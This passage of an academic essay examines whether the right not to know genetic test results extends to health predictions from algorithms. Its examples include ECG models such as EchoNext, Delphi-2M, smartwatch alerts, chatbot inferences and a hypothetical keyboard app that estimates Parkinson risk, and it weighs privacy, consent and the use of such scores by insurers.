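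The American Society of Human Genetics and the World Health Organization both accept disclosure without consent in limited circumstances, though *Ethical and Psychosocial Issues Associated with Genetic Testing* (2025) describes such conditions as often vague. The American society's 1998 statement is fairly precise. It allows a doctor to warn an identifiable relative if attempts to persuade the patient to do so have failed and the harm is serious, foreseeable and highly likely. Prevention, treatment or early monitoring must also be likely to help. Most writers who accept an override set similar conditions.

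These conditions were designed for deciding when a doctor may break a patient's confidence. To tell patients something they have refused to hear, a doctor must also show that their own knowledge is what would protect the other person. The case of Harris and Keywood's HIV patient meets this test if the doctor knows of a partner at risk. Treatment can stop the patient from passing on the virus through sex, but the patient can't properly consent to it without knowing what it is for. The doctor should first try to persuade the patient to hear the result, or at least to use condoms. If that fails, the doctor has a strong case for telling the patient the result.

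The same reasoning rarely works for inherited disease. If a woman refuses to hear that she carries a BRCA2 variant, telling her would not protect her sister, who needs a warning and a test of her own. Lucassen and Roy Gilbar argue that a doctor can tell a relative about a family risk without identifying the patient, though in a small family the sister might guess who it is. Many relatives do not act on a warning, and often fewer than half of those at risk take the test.

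Huntington disease is a harder case because nobody can prevent it. If only medical treatment counts as an effective remedy, no relative's interest could justify disclosure. But ABC wanted the information to decide whether to continue a pregnancy, and Yip took that interest seriously. The interest in making that decision is a good reason to consider warning someone who is pregnant or planning a child, unless she has said she would rather not know. It is a much weaker reason to force a result on a person at risk who has refused it, since a couple can use exclusion testing to avoid passing on the mutation without the parent learning whether they carry it.

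## How algorithms produce health information nobody asked for

A woman who refuses a test for Huntington's disease knows that no laboratory holds her result. She can be much less sure what a computer model could infer from data she has shared for other reasons, such as a recording of her heart, a photograph of her eye or her questions to a chatbot.

Doctors order an electrocardiogram (ECG), a ten-second recording of the heart's electrical activity, to look for an abnormal rhythm, a blocked artery or an old heart attack. An ECG doesn't normally show them structural heart disease, such as a faulty valve or weakened heart muscle, so they use a more expensive ultrasound scan for that. NewYork-Presbyterian (2026), a New York hospital group, announced in June that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared EchoNext, a model that detects structural heart disease from the ECG alone. An ECG ordered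 because of a patient's racing pulse may now also provide evidence about her heart valves.

### From a recording to a flag

The developers of EchoNext started with more than 700,000 ECGs from patients who had also had an ultrasound. This is secondary use, meaning the use of health data for a purpose other than the care for which the hospital collected them. During training, a program adjusted the model until its output matched the ultrasound findings as closely as possible, and nobody had to specify which features of the ECG mattered.

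The hospital can then run the model on a new patient's ECG. The model gives a risk score for how likely she is to have the disease. The hospital sets a threshold, and she gets a flag if her score is above it. Staff may store the flag in her record, show it to her doctor or book her an ultrasound.

Errors can enter before training begins, because medical records show what doctors wrote down and what a database included. Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, trained a model called Delphi-2M on the medical histories of about 400,000 volunteers in UK Biobank, a British research study. The study had hospital records for some volunteers but not for others, and the model learned this pattern too. Hospitals diagnose 93% of blood poisoning cases, and the model predicted a rate of blood poisoning eight times as high in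 people who had any other hospital record as in people who had none. Some of that difference is real, since people who go to hospital are sicker, but some of it reflects missing hospital records.

The answers that a model learns from can also be wrong. If an ultrasound report did not mention a problem, EchoNext's developers assumed that the patient did not have it. *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* (Otabor, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) checked this assumption for one valve disease while testing EchoNext-Mini, a public version of the model, on 45,878 patients at a Boston hospital. Under the assumption, 40,606 patients would have counted as free of the disease, but 278 of them had it. Those 278 were fewer than 1% of that group, but about one in eight of all the patients with the disease.

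Isleyen and Bulut (2026), in *The ECG–echocardiography interval in EchoNext-Mini validation*, point out that some patients had their ultrasound months after the ECG, so it may show a disease that developed in between. This affects only a minority, because about three quarters had the scan within 15 days. They also point out that every patient in the test already had a referral for an ultrasound. This is more serious for people who never asked to be screened, because a model that works on patients whom doctors suspect of heart disease may work less well on everyone else.

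A model may also be less accurate at a new hospital. Researchers usually measure accuracy by the AUROC, which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random person with the condition than to a random person without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. EchoNext-Mini's AUROC fell slightly, from 0.82 on patients in New York to 0.79 on patients in Boston, but for the valve disease it fell from 0.86 to 0.78.

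An algorithm can rank patients well by risk and still give them badly misleading scores. The average score for the same valve disease in Boston was 40%, though only 5% of patients had it. A patient who saw a score of 40% would think she had almost an even chance of a diseased valve. Otabor and colleagues found the same problem in the scores for every individual condition, and in the New York data. A simple adjustment largely corrected it, but a hospital has to know the adjustment is needed.

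A lower threshold catches more disease but raises more false alarms. *Prediction Models for In-Hospital Delirium Using Routinely Collected Electronic Health Record Data*, a 2026 review, recommends that researchers report how many patients each plausible threshold would flag, how many flags would be wrong, how many cases it would miss and how much work would follow. Hospitals need these figures to judge which thresholds they have enough staff and scanners to handle, so a patient may be flagged at one hospital but not at another simply because the second has fewer scanners.

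Finally, a flagged patient may never get a follow-up test. According to NewYork-Presbyterian's *AI Model EchoNext Receives FDA Clearance to Aid Early Detection*, researchers ran EchoNext on nearly 85,000 patients who had never had a heart ultrasound. The model flagged about 9% of them, and only about half of those later had an ultrasound, which left nearly 4,000 people with a flag that no scan had confirmed or ruled out.

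### What a flag tells the person

Suppose a hospital runs a model on 10,000 people, of whom 100 will develop a certain disease. The model flags 90% of those who will develop it (90% sensitivity) and clears 90% of those who will not (90% specificity).

| | Will develop the disease | Will not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

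Only 90 of the 1,080 flagged people will develop the disease, so the model's positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have or will develop the condition, is 8.3%. Eleven in twelve flags are false alarms. Of the 8,920 people without a flag, 10 will fall ill, or 0.11%. Everyone started with an estimated risk of 1%, so the model has produced new health information about all 10,000 people, including the great majority, whose estimated risk fell.

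The general formula is

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

where prevalence is the share of the group who have or will develop the disease. The rarer the disease, the more the false alarms outnumber the correct flags. To make 90% of its flags correct in this group, the model would need a specificity of about 99.9%.

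*Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs*, a 2026 review, describes an ECG model that detects hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle that often runs in families, with 87% sensitivity and 90% specificity. About one person in 500 has the condition. If a hospital ran the model on the general population, fewer than 2% of the people it flagged would have it. *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools*, a review of similar models, reports one with 90% sensitivity, and 42% of its flags were correct. Its flags were more likely to be correct because it looked for several heart problems at once.

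A Huntington test is far more informative than a flag from the model. It changes the woman's estimated risk from 50% to nearly 100% or nearly zero, while a flag in the worked example raises a person's estimated risk from 1% to 8.3%. Part of the difference comes from the starting risk of the people tested. If the hospital ran the same model only on people with a 50% risk, 90% of its flags would be correct. But the Huntington test also detects the cause of the disease, whereas the model detects only a resemblance to people who became ill. A result of 40 repeats therefore means almost the same thing in someone with no family history.

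A weak flag can still be useful to a hospital. If a safe, cheap scan can confirm or rule out the disease, doctors can find 90 of the 100 cases by scanning 1,080 people instead of 10,000. Each flagged person waits a few weeks for an answer. If no such scan exists, as with many predictions about diseases that have not begun, a flagged person knows only that her risk is 8.3%.

### Heart recordings, eye photographs and scans

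Doctors receive EchoNext's results and decide what to tell the patient. In a comparison on 3,200 ECGs, the model identified 77% of structural heart problems, while cardiologists found 64% unaided and 69% with its help. Among flagged patients who then had their first ultrasound, nearly three quarters had structural heart disease. That share is much higher than 8.3%, mainly because the disease is common in hospital patients. But doctors may have ordered scans for the patients they were already worried about, so the share among everyone flagged could be lower. These figures come from NewYork-Presbyterian, which helped develop the model and fund the company behind it.

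The hospital group also describes a 45-year-old man who came to its emergency department in Queens, short of breath after breathing wildfire smoke. Doctors treated him for asthma and sent him home. He was part of a trial of EchoNext, which flagged his ECG, and an ultrasound showed advanced disease of the heart muscle. Further tests found a rare variant in the LMNA gene that can cause sudden death. Six months after the diagnosis, he had a heart transplant. The flag may well have saved his life, but it also meant that a man who sought help for his breathing learned he had a genetic variant that his relatives may share.

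Other models predict diseases that have not started, or that have little to do with the heart. *Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography for the prediction of future type 2 diabetes mellitus* (Pastika, Patlatzoglou and colleagues, 2026) describes a diabetes model built from more than a million ECGs. The model's C-index, which is like the AUROC but accounts for when people fall ill, was moderate at best, between 0.63 and 0.69 in three groups of patients and volunteers. Still, the quarter of people with the highest scores developed diabetes at roughly four to seven and a half times the rate of the lowest quarter. A version that uses a single ECG lead, as a watch might, did almost as well.

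The least welcome prediction from an ECG is probably death. *Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography for predicting mortality and major adverse cardiovascular events*, a 2026 review, describes a model built from over 2.3 million ECGs that predicts death within a year and worked even on recordings that doctors had read as normal. Across eight studies of short-term mortality, AUROCs ranged from 0.71 to 0.89. A predicted risk of death may give the doctor no particular disease to treat. In *Physicians’ perspectives on artificial intelligence in electrocardiography in clinical practice* (Allgårdh, Helgesson and Kihlbom, 2026), physicians interviewed in Stockholm foresaw difficulties with findings that went beyond the reason for the ECG.

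Opticians and eye clinics photograph the retina to look for eye disease. *Dynamic Oculomics for Diagnostic Monitoring* (Avitabile, Toro and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that the same photographs contain information about a person's age, sex, smoking, blood pressure and blood sugar. In the best-known study, which Google researchers published in 2018, a model distinguished smokers from non-smokers with an AUROC of 0.71 and men from women with an AUROC of 0.97. Eye doctors had no way of telling a person's sex from a retinal photograph. Researchers have since used other models to link retinal photographs to dementia and early death.

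Predicting disease from images of the eye has been less impressive than predicting a person's sex. In people with diabetes, measurements of the retina's blood vessels improved predictions of high blood pressure but did little to improve predictions of heart or kidney disease. Avitabile and colleagues also point out that one photograph can't show whether damage is old or getting worse. The result normally goes to whoever ran the model, perhaps an optician who has no training in explaining a dementia risk.

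Radiologists were producing unrequested findings long before they had AI. A chest scan also shows part of the liver, and radiologists routinely examine everything in the image. On average, 23.6% of examinations have an incidental finding, according to a figure cited in *Can we revolutionize diagnostic imaging by keeping Pandora's box closed?* (Kwee, Yakar and colleagues, 2023). The paper describes a 72-year-old woman whose chest scan for breathing trouble showed a spot on her liver. Over three years, she had two biopsies, another type of liver scan and five MRI scans before her doctors concluded that the spot was harmless.

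Software can now search scans automatically, for instance by estimating bone density from a chest scan, and can search old scans as easily as new ones. For many findings, nobody knows how accurately it identifies those that would harm the patient. To learn whether a small kidney tumour would ever have caused harm, doctors would have to leave it alone, but they usually remove or biopsy it once they know about it. Kwee and colleagues consider most of this searching poor care, but acknowledge that the vast majority of patients want radiologists to find everything.

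### Forecasts from medical records

Doctors keep records to treat patients, and hospitals use them for billing. The model Delphi-2M estimates a person's future rates of more than 1,000 diseases from their past diagnoses, their age at each one, and their sex, weight, smoking and drinking. Its average AUROC was 0.76 for the next diagnosis, 0.70 for those ten years ahead, and 0.67 when Shmatko and colleagues applied it to records from 1.9 million Danes. It predicted heart disease and dementia about as well as the scores doctors already use, but predicted diabetes less well than a single blood test.

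Delphi-2M can also simulate a person's future medical history, but most of the diagnoses it generates are wrong. Shmatko and colleagues had it continue the histories of about 63,000 people from the age of 60. In the first year, 17% of the generated diagnoses were correct, compared with 12% to 13% for predictions from age and sex alone. After 20 years, less than 14% were correct.

Even a large increase in predicted risk may leave the actual risk low. One volunteer's digestive problems had raised their predicted risk of pancreatic cancer 19-fold just before doctors diagnosed it at 68. The cancer is so rare that 19 times the usual risk at that age is still only around 1% a year, so most people with the same frightening score would not have had the cancer.

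Delphi-2M is a research model, and Shmatko and colleagues suggest that its successors could help doctors choose patients for screening. They also suggest that insurers could use predictions combined across many people. Larger models already exist. According to *TWICE* (2026), a paper on forecasting for intensive-care patients, a model named CoMET was trained on the records of 118 million patients, and another applied Delphi-2M's design to 1.7 million patients of a single American health system.

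### Watches, phones and conversations

A smartwatch can send health information directly to its wearer. AAFP's *Smartwatch Screening for Hypertension*, an article for American family doctors, explains how the Apple Watch checks for high blood pressure. An optical sensor records the wearer's pulse over 30 days, and the watch alerts the wearer if an algorithm finds a suspicious pattern in the recordings. Its sensitivity is 41.2%, so it misses more than half of the people with the condition, and its specificity is 92.3%.

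Most of the Apple Watch's high blood pressure alerts are nevertheless correct. HealthDay's *Apple Watch may not identify all individuals with undiagnosed hypertension* reports a February 2026 estimate by Cohen and colleagues that 69.1% of American adults who get an alert have high blood pressure. The watch's alerts are more often correct than those of the model in the worked example because high blood pressure is so common, affecting about three in ten of the people in the estimate. About a fifth of those who get no alert also have it and may be falsely reassured. MedTech Dive notes that the figures also vary by age, race and ethnicity.

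Many watches also look for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes, though many of their owners bought them to count steps. In *Accuracy of Smartwatches in the Detection of Atrial Fibrillation*, a 2025 analysis of earlier studies, watches detected 94.8% of cases overall, but Fitbits detected only 65.6%. *What’s the best way to leverage 31 million days of ECG data?* estimates that half a billion watches have the necessary sensor, and cautions that their sensitivity in different populations is unknown.

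Phones also record where people go, how they move and how they type. *Stakeholder Perspectives on Humanistic Implementation of Computer Perception in Health Care* (Kostick-Quenet, Hurley and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to infer mood, suicide risk or an approaching bipolar relapse from such data. The result may go to a psychiatrist, but an insurer or employer might obtain it if a consumer company controls the data. Of the 102 patients, carers, clinicians, developers and scholars interviewed for the study, 86% raised privacy concerns.

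Researchers have rarely tested these tools on large and varied groups. *Digital Phenotyping in Health Research* (Badier, Lafitte and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 162 health studies that used phones and wearable devices. Half had 96 participants or fewer, only 17% reported a predictive model, and few of those properly explained how they had checked it. The review excluded studies that only validated a device or algorithm, so the field may be in somewhat better shape than these figures suggest. Even so, the review gives no good reason to trust inferences from phone data about anyone's mental health.

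Conversations with chatbots may reveal the most, because people volunteer so much. *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models* (Liu and Liu, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week. Companies may combine what users write with other data and use it for advertising or profiling. In the United States, the health privacy law that binds hospitals mostly doesn't cover these conversations.

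A language model can infer facts about a user that the user never stated. In 2023, researchers at ETH Zurich reported that GPT-4 could guess facts such as a Reddit user's location, income and sex from their comments with up to 85% accuracy. Models have improved a great deal since then, but researchers know much less about how accurately a model can infer an illness from ordinary conversation.

Suppose the woman from the Huntington family asks a chatbot about her father's care, then about sleeping badly, and a month later about why she keeps dropping things. A chatbot with access to all three conversations could suggest that her symptoms have begun. It might be wrong, since tired people drop things too. But she asked only why she was dropping things, and she had refused a blood test specifically to avoid hearing anything of this kind.

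### How an inference differs from a genetic test

Before a genetic test, a clinic can ask whether the patient wants the result. An algorithmic inference may use data that has been in the hospital's files for years. The man in Queens needed an ECG regardless of how anyone planned to use it. A hospital could now run a new model on a recording from 2010, and the patient would have no appointment at which to object.

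*Predicting* (2024), a report by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, examines AI systems that combine many small genetic variations into a risk score. It warns that people who give their genomic data for such analysis can do little to limit what others may infer from it, now or later.

Scores also change. The number of repeats in a Huntington gene is, for practical purposes, fixed for life, so a patient needs to hear it at most once. Delphi-2M recalculates its predictions whenever a new diagnosis enters the record. A person told in March that her risk was high might worry for three months and then have an ordinary score in June. Destroying an unread result protects a patient well under the German Act, but it offers much less protection against an algorithmic score, because anyone with the data and the model can produce the score again in seconds.

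A predicted risk depends on the model as well as the person. Two competent laboratories should count the same number of DNA repeats. But a model that uses only a woman's age and sex might place her in a group in which 1% will develop a disease, while one that also uses her ECG might place her in a group in which 8.3% will. Both figures can be correct, because each is the rate of disease among people like her, and the models define "like her" differently. The second figure is more informative, but neither is a fact about her body in the way the number of repeats is. If she asks not to know "her risk", it is therefore unclear which figure she means.

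It is also often unclear what she should do about a score. A woman with a BRCA2 variant can have scans or surgery, but Shmatko and colleagues warn against reading Delphi-2M's patterns as causes, so a patient can't learn from a high score what to change. If believing they have a bad gene can make people give up sooner on a treadmill, a mistaken flag might harm the 990 people with false alarms in the worked example in similar ways, though nobody has shown this for risk scores. Genetic results and algorithmic scores differ here only in degree. The APOE result that James Watson declined is also uncertain, and the Ada Lovelace Institute and Nuffield Council on Bioethics note that genetic risk scores can be quite inaccurate, particularly for people without European ancestry.

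Who holds the information may matter most. A Huntington's test result is normally held by a clinic whose staff have professional duties, know what the result means and offer counselling. A smartwatch or chatbot company may hold health inferences about millions of people its employees have never met. It may tell them abruptly, for example through a watch alert, or it may tell them nothing and use the inferences to choose which advertisements they see. A man could then get his first hint that he is predicted to develop dementia from an advertisement for a memory clinic.

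## Whether the right extends to algorithmic inference

Suppose that Paul, who is 55, installs a keyboard app on his phone for better spelling suggestions. The app records the timing of his keystrokes. Parkinson disease can slow a person's fingers before anyone notices a tremor, and the app's maker uses a model to estimate each user's risk of having the disease. Paul's estimated risk is high, though he feels well and nobody in his family has had Parkinson disease.

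Paul could object to the company telling him the score, to its having calculated the score at all, or to anyone using the score to decide how to treat him. Only the first objection concerns a right not to know, though all three sound like complaints about privacy. If the company sells the score to an insurer without telling Paul, it may wrong him badly, but he still doesn't know the score. If the app instead calculates the score on his phone, shows it to him and deletes it, nobody else learns anything about him, but he has received news he might have wanted to avoid.

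### Who knows what about Paul

Wei, Carney and colleagues (2026), in *From Defense to Advocacy*, describe inferences using the Johari window, a diagram from 1955 that sorts facts about a person by whether the person knows them and whether others do. For Paul's score, it looks like this:

| | The company has the score | The company does not have the score |
|---|---|---|
| Paul knows his risk | He may object to how others use it | He may want to keep it secret |
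| Paul does not know | He may want the company to stay silent, or to tell him | He may want nobody to calculate it |

The right not to know can help Paul only while he does not know about his condition. If a neurologist has already diagnosed him, the right no longer helps, though he can still care about confidentiality and how an insurer treats him.

Wei and colleagues worry most about facts that companies know and users don't, and they expect AI to multiply such facts. They propose software agents that would work out what companies could infer about a user and show it to her, so that she could suppress it or use it to her advantage. This would help someone who wants to know, but if Paul would rather not know, an agent meant to protect him could tell him that he may have an incurable disease.

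### Whether the company may calculate the score

Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, denies that people have a privacy claim against inferences as such. Under Mainz's Inference Principle, anyone who obtains information legitimately may infer whatever they like from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. In one example, Smith tells Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis. Smith does not realise that this means his kidneys have failed, and does not want Tom to know about his kidneys. Tom infers that Smith's kidneys have failed, and it would be strange to say that this inference violated Smith's rights.

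The argument is convincing for Tom, who can hardly stop himself from making the inference, but less so for a company, which has to build a model, run it on its users and store the results. Mainz also argues that people who give up their privacy over some information give it up over whatever others can infer from it, because information is "closed under entailment". But slow typing does not entail Parkinson disease. The company has to combine Paul's data with data about other people, and even then it gets only a probability.

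A concession in one of Mainz's footnotes may matter more in practice. If Tom had asked about the dialysis because he knew what it would reveal, and knew that Smith did not, he might have obtained the information by deception, and the principle would not protect him. The same may be true of a company that records keystrokes to look for brain disease while telling users that it is improving their spelling suggestions.

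Fessenko, in *Privacy Implications of AI-Enabled Predictive Analytics in Clinical Diagnostics*, argues that a prediction can itself diminish a patient's privacy. When software predicts a patient's condition from other people's data, it changes her "health identity", Fessenko's term for the picture of her health that others act on, without her involvement. That picture may also be wrong. One program rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk because its data showed few deaths among them, but few had died because hospitals usually admitted them at once to prevent complications.

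This argument would also count against ordinary diagnosis. A doctor who diagnoses asthma changes the picture of a patient's health without her help, and relies on what medicine has learned from other patients. Fessenko is more persuasive about control, arguing that hospitals should tell patients that they use predictive software, let them refuse it, and show those who accept it any important predictions so that they can reject or correct them. But showing them the predictions assumes that everyone who agrees to the analysis wants to hear the results. Paul might let a doctor monitor his typing but ask to hear nothing until there was something to treat.

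If Paul has refused to hear his score, the company has less reason to calculate it, and none if the score's only purpose was to inform him. One member of the Parkinson panel that Luckhaus and colleagues interviewed thought that running AI for people who don't want the results might waste resources. An unused score can also leak. But these reasons don't establish a right against the calculation, because a hospital may have other good reasons for it, such as planning how many neurologists it will need.

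### What supports a claim not to be told

The argument from autonomy protects a decision to refuse information, and Paul has made no such decision. He can't refuse a Parkinson score if he doesn't know that a keyboard can produce one. The company may mention the score in its terms of use, but hardly anyone reads those. Yom-Tov and Cherlow (2020), in *Ethical Challenges and Opportunities Associated With the Ability to Perform Medical Screening*, found that 0.05% of about 116 million users of a search engine opened its terms of use in a month.

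An app needs permission to read the photos or calendar on someone's phone, but the permission request names only the data, not what the app could infer from them. In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) built an app to show people such inferences. With permission, it collected up to ten photos from a participant's phone, along with contacts, calendar entries and current location. A language model then guessed at sensitive facts about the participant and explained each guess. Seeing the guesses significantly changed how willing the 465 participants were to share such data, which suggests that many had not understood what they were agreeing to.

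Paul can't learn what his keyboard reveals in this way without risking the news he might refuse. The company could instead show every user an example based on an invented person. Paul would then know that typing can reveal signs of brain disease, and could decline to hear about his own. His refusal would be less informed than that of the woman from the Huntington family, because he doesn't know his odds, but he would know what kind of news he was turning down. Autonomy gives the company little reason to withhold findings from users who never see such an example.

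Laurie's argument from privacy applies even if the person has not already refused the information, and most of Laurie's considerations favour not telling Paul. Parkinson disease has no cure, the score is uncertain, and Paul asked only for help with his spelling. A person who buys a watch because it can detect an irregular heartbeat has invited the alert, and doctors can treat the condition. But the buyer has not invited a Parkinson score that the manufacturer adds later in a software update.

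Privacy therefore gives most users their best claim not to be told, since most will never have said whether they want to know. But it creates only a presumption against telling them. Researchers have used search histories to look for signs of several cancers. If a company had good evidence that a user had a cancer curable only if caught early, its reason to tell her could easily outweigh the intrusion.

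The argument from harm depends on how people react to an uncertain score, and on how many people get one for each person who is ill. Suppose the keyboard has 100,000 users of about Paul's age, of whom 200 have early Parkinson disease. If the model flags 80% of those 200 and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, it will flag 160 people who have the disease and 4,990 who don't. Since Paul was flagged, his chance of having the disease is about 3%. If the company alerted everyone it flagged, it would frighten about 31 people without the disease for each person it warned correctly.

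Some people would not be troubled by a 3% risk. The adults in the REVEAL trial coped well with an uncertain genetic risk, but unlike Paul, they had agreed to the test and had clinicians to explain the result. Ursin and colleagues point out that a doctor cannot tell a patient why an opaque model has predicted a severe illness. In interview studies they cite, people who were told that their amyloid was elevated understood that they were more likely, but not certain, to develop Alzheimer's disease. They still wanted to know how doctors had decided what counted as elevated. Ursin and colleagues conclude that doctors should offer AI predictions of Alzheimer's to people without symptoms only on request.

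Uncertainty can also last a long time. Some members of the Parkinson panel described distressing appointments, including one where a doctor said the symptoms meant either brain cancer or Parkinson disease and left the question open over a weekend. A neurologist examined Paul and found nothing wrong, but could not promise him that the disease would never appear, so his uncertainty might last years.

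The right not to know is more useful if it covers predictions about a person whether or not they turn out to be correct. One could object that a false alarm falls outside the right because it doesn't give Paul knowledge. But when the alert arrives, Paul can't tell whether it is false, and it intrudes on him and may frighten him either way.

### What a company owes its users

A person has a right not to be told something only if someone else has a duty not to tell them, and a keyboard company may have few duties to its users beyond those in their contract.

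Yom-Tov, who works at Microsoft Research, and Cherlow discuss a dermatologist in a shopping-mall lift who notices that the stranger in front of her has a mole that looks cancerous. Although the stranger is not her patient and expects no diagnosis, some ethicists think she has a duty to offer her opinion, especially if the stranger needs urgent treatment. On that view, someone outside any medical relationship can have a duty to speak. It is even easier to see how an outsider could have a duty to stay silent, because a stranger can intrude on Paul as easily as his own doctor can.

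Davies bases a doctor's duty not to tell partly on doctors' institutional power over patients and their ignorance of patients' reasons. Both apply to a company that monitors millions of people, so the duty carries over fairly well. The company also lacks a clinic's counsellors, so it has another reason to stay silent about a disease like Paul's and to involve doctors before it looks for diseases they can treat.

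Yom-Tov and Cherlow warn that users who know a search engine screens for disease may take the absence of a warning as reassurance and put off seeing a doctor. A company that advertises such a service has to deliver the warnings it promised, at least to users who signed up for them. If a company has promised no warnings, their absence does not create this false security.

Yom-Tov and Cherlow compare five ways for a search engine to tell users about a suspected disease. It could display a prominent notice, adjust the search results, show advertisements for diagnostic questionnaires, ask each new user whether they want alerts, or run a separate service that people join. Yom-Tov and Cherlow reserve the notice for extreme cases, such as a user who intends suicide, and think advertisements strike the best balance, because a user who clicks on one has chosen to learn more.

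A company can train its advertising system to find the people most at risk. If a woman knows this and sees "Worried you have diabetes?", she learns that she may be at risk before she decides whether to click, much as a BRCA2 carrier does when a researcher phones only carriers. Asking every new user the same question, and staying silent unless they say yes, avoids this problem. Yom-Tov and Cherlow find this approach harder to design and more of a burden on users, particularly those who browse privately and so look new each time. Those drawbacks seem minor compared with hinting at a disease to people who never asked.

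### Accurate but unwelcome inferences

Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, studied how people react when they see what a language model can infer about them. They recruited 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States and built a tool that analyzed each participant's past conversations. The tool first extracted facts the participant had stated, then inferred things they had not stated about their identity, personality, interests, habits, relationships and goals. In each of these six categories, the participant chose one inference, and the tool added the one it rated most sensitive among the rest. Participants rated 215 inferences in all, 12 each except for one participant who had 11.

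The participants reported far more interest than fear or distress, and their average comfort with the inferences was 4 out of 5. But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Participants rated 166 of the 215 inferences as accurate. They were uncomfortable with 15 of these and with 22 of the inaccurate ones. They also did not think 23 of the accurate inferences were useful for the system to know.

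Participants were much less comfortable with inferences they found both intrusive and surprising (an average comfort rating of 1.74) than with those they found intrusive but unsurprising (3.17). This supports telling people in advance what kinds of inference a system can make, although participants might have disliked the surprising inferences for other reasons too.

The study's numbers are weaker evidence about the right not to know than they appear, because people can dislike an inference without having wanted to stay ignorant of anything. One participant was uneasy about an accurate inference that connected legal records with gender identity, and another about one that revealed unpublished research plans. Both already knew the facts and objected to the system inferring them. One woman's case is closer to the right not to know, because an inference about how she had coped with caring for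 someone during intensive coursework brought back painful memories. Another participant enjoyed discovering patterns he had never noticed, and compared the tool to a journal.

Everyone in the study had also agreed to see the inferences. The group was small, fairly young and very familiar with AI, and the tool may not infer what ChatGPT itself would. The researchers did not collect inferences that participants kept to themselves, so the most unwelcome ones may be missing from the published examples. None of those examples predicts serious disease. The study can't show how Paul would react to his score.

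It does show that participants cared who used an inference. Their average comfort rating was 3.75 when the AI company used it to improve later conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used it, and 2.34 when other companies' tools acted on it. They had chosen to deal with the AI company, and some feared that advertisers would exploit their health problems or other weaknesses.

### Scores that people never see

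The strongest objection to letting Paul stay ignorant is that he can't challenge the use of a score he has never heard of. If an insurer buys his score and charges him more for cover, he has good reason to complain, since he probably doesn't have the disease. But the insurer could even present its secrecy as respect for his right not to know.

Privacy International's *We should know all our data and profiles* demands that people have full access to everything that organisations have derived, inferred or predicted about them, and that nobody keep secret profiles. This is compatible with a right not to know, because Privacy International expects people to get the information by requesting it. A company can say nothing about a person's profile until they ask for it, then give them all of it. By asking, they waive their right not to know, so the company can't use that right as a reason to refuse.

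Access on request works well for someone who is curious or suspicious. Paul has to know that the company keeps a profile of him before he can ask for it, but the company can tell all its users that it keeps profiles without revealing anything about him. A more serious weakness is that few people will ask. If users request their profiles as rarely as they open the terms of use, the vast majority of profiles will stay secret in practice.

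The reply fails when somebody acts on the score. If Paul asks the insurer why his premium has gone up, an honest answer will reveal his risk of Parkinson disease. Mühlhoff (2021), in *Predictive privacy*, describes how a business can obscure such a prediction by labelling it an "insurance risk coefficient" rather than a likelihood of developing cancer. A label like that would spare Paul the news but give him nothing to dispute, so he cannot both remain ignorant of the prediction and challenge it.

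Even if Paul chooses to learn what was inferred about him, his challenge may fail because he can't prove that he will never develop Parkinson disease. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that neither European nor Indian data protection law specifies how a person should show that an inference is inaccurate.

Mühlhoff is mainly concerned with how organisations use predictions. Mühlhoff defines a violation of predictive privacy as predicting sensitive information about a person from many other people's data, against that person's will or without their knowledge, when the prediction leads to decisions that affect anyone's wellbeing or freedom. The prediction need not be correct. Mühlhoff leaves open whether a prediction that nobody acts on can wrong a person, though the philosopher Rima Basu has argued that we can wrong people by what we believe about them.

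On this account, much of the wrong comes from treating a probability as a fact. According to the model, about 3% of people who type like Paul have Parkinson disease, which is mostly information about other people. An insurer that treats him as a future patient has crossed what Mühlhoff calls the "prediction gap". Paul also can't protect himself simply by guarding his own data, because the company learned what slow typing means from thousands of other users. Mühlhoff therefore thinks people have to protect predictive privacy collectively.

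Mühlhoff recognises that people with an incurable genetic disease might not "ever want to know" about it, but wants organisations to show people the inferences about them, as probabilities, before acting on them. This would help protect people from unfair decisions, since someone whose risk is only 3% could see that and challenge an insurer before it decided anything. But people who would rather not know would also be told, every time an organisation wanted to use their score.

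Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019), in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, offer a way to protect Paul that doesn't depend on telling him. Their proposal covers high-risk inferences, which invade privacy, damage reputations, or are hard to verify but influence important decisions. Before making such an inference, an organisation would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the intended purpose, and whether the data and methods are accurate and reliable. People could later challenge unreasonable inferences. They think data protection law gives people some control over how organisations collect their data but very little over how organisations evaluate them, and they call for a "right on how to be seen".

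A regulator could examine the company's explanation without knowing Paul's name. The insurer might well pass the reliability test, because people with a flag are about 15 times as likely to have the disease as the average user, and insurers price risk across large groups. It should have more trouble explaining why it is acceptable to base Paul's premium on keystrokes he typed to get spelling suggestions. The later right of challenge is less useful to him, since he would have to know about the inference to exercise it.

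Paul may still have a right to stay ignorant, but the objection shows that this right is dangerous on its own. If a company won't tell people about their scores unless they ask, it should not use those scores against them, or let anyone else do so. Otherwise the people who most want to avoid bad news would be the easiest to treat unfairly.

### Pregnancy, sexual orientation and personality

The idea of a right not to know is not limited to disease. If one man has an interest in learning that he is not a child's father, as Schaefer and Savulescu argue, another may have an interest in not being told. In the survey of deliberate ignorance, most German respondents said they would not want a forecast of whether they would divorce. A model might one day try to make that forecast from a couple's messages.

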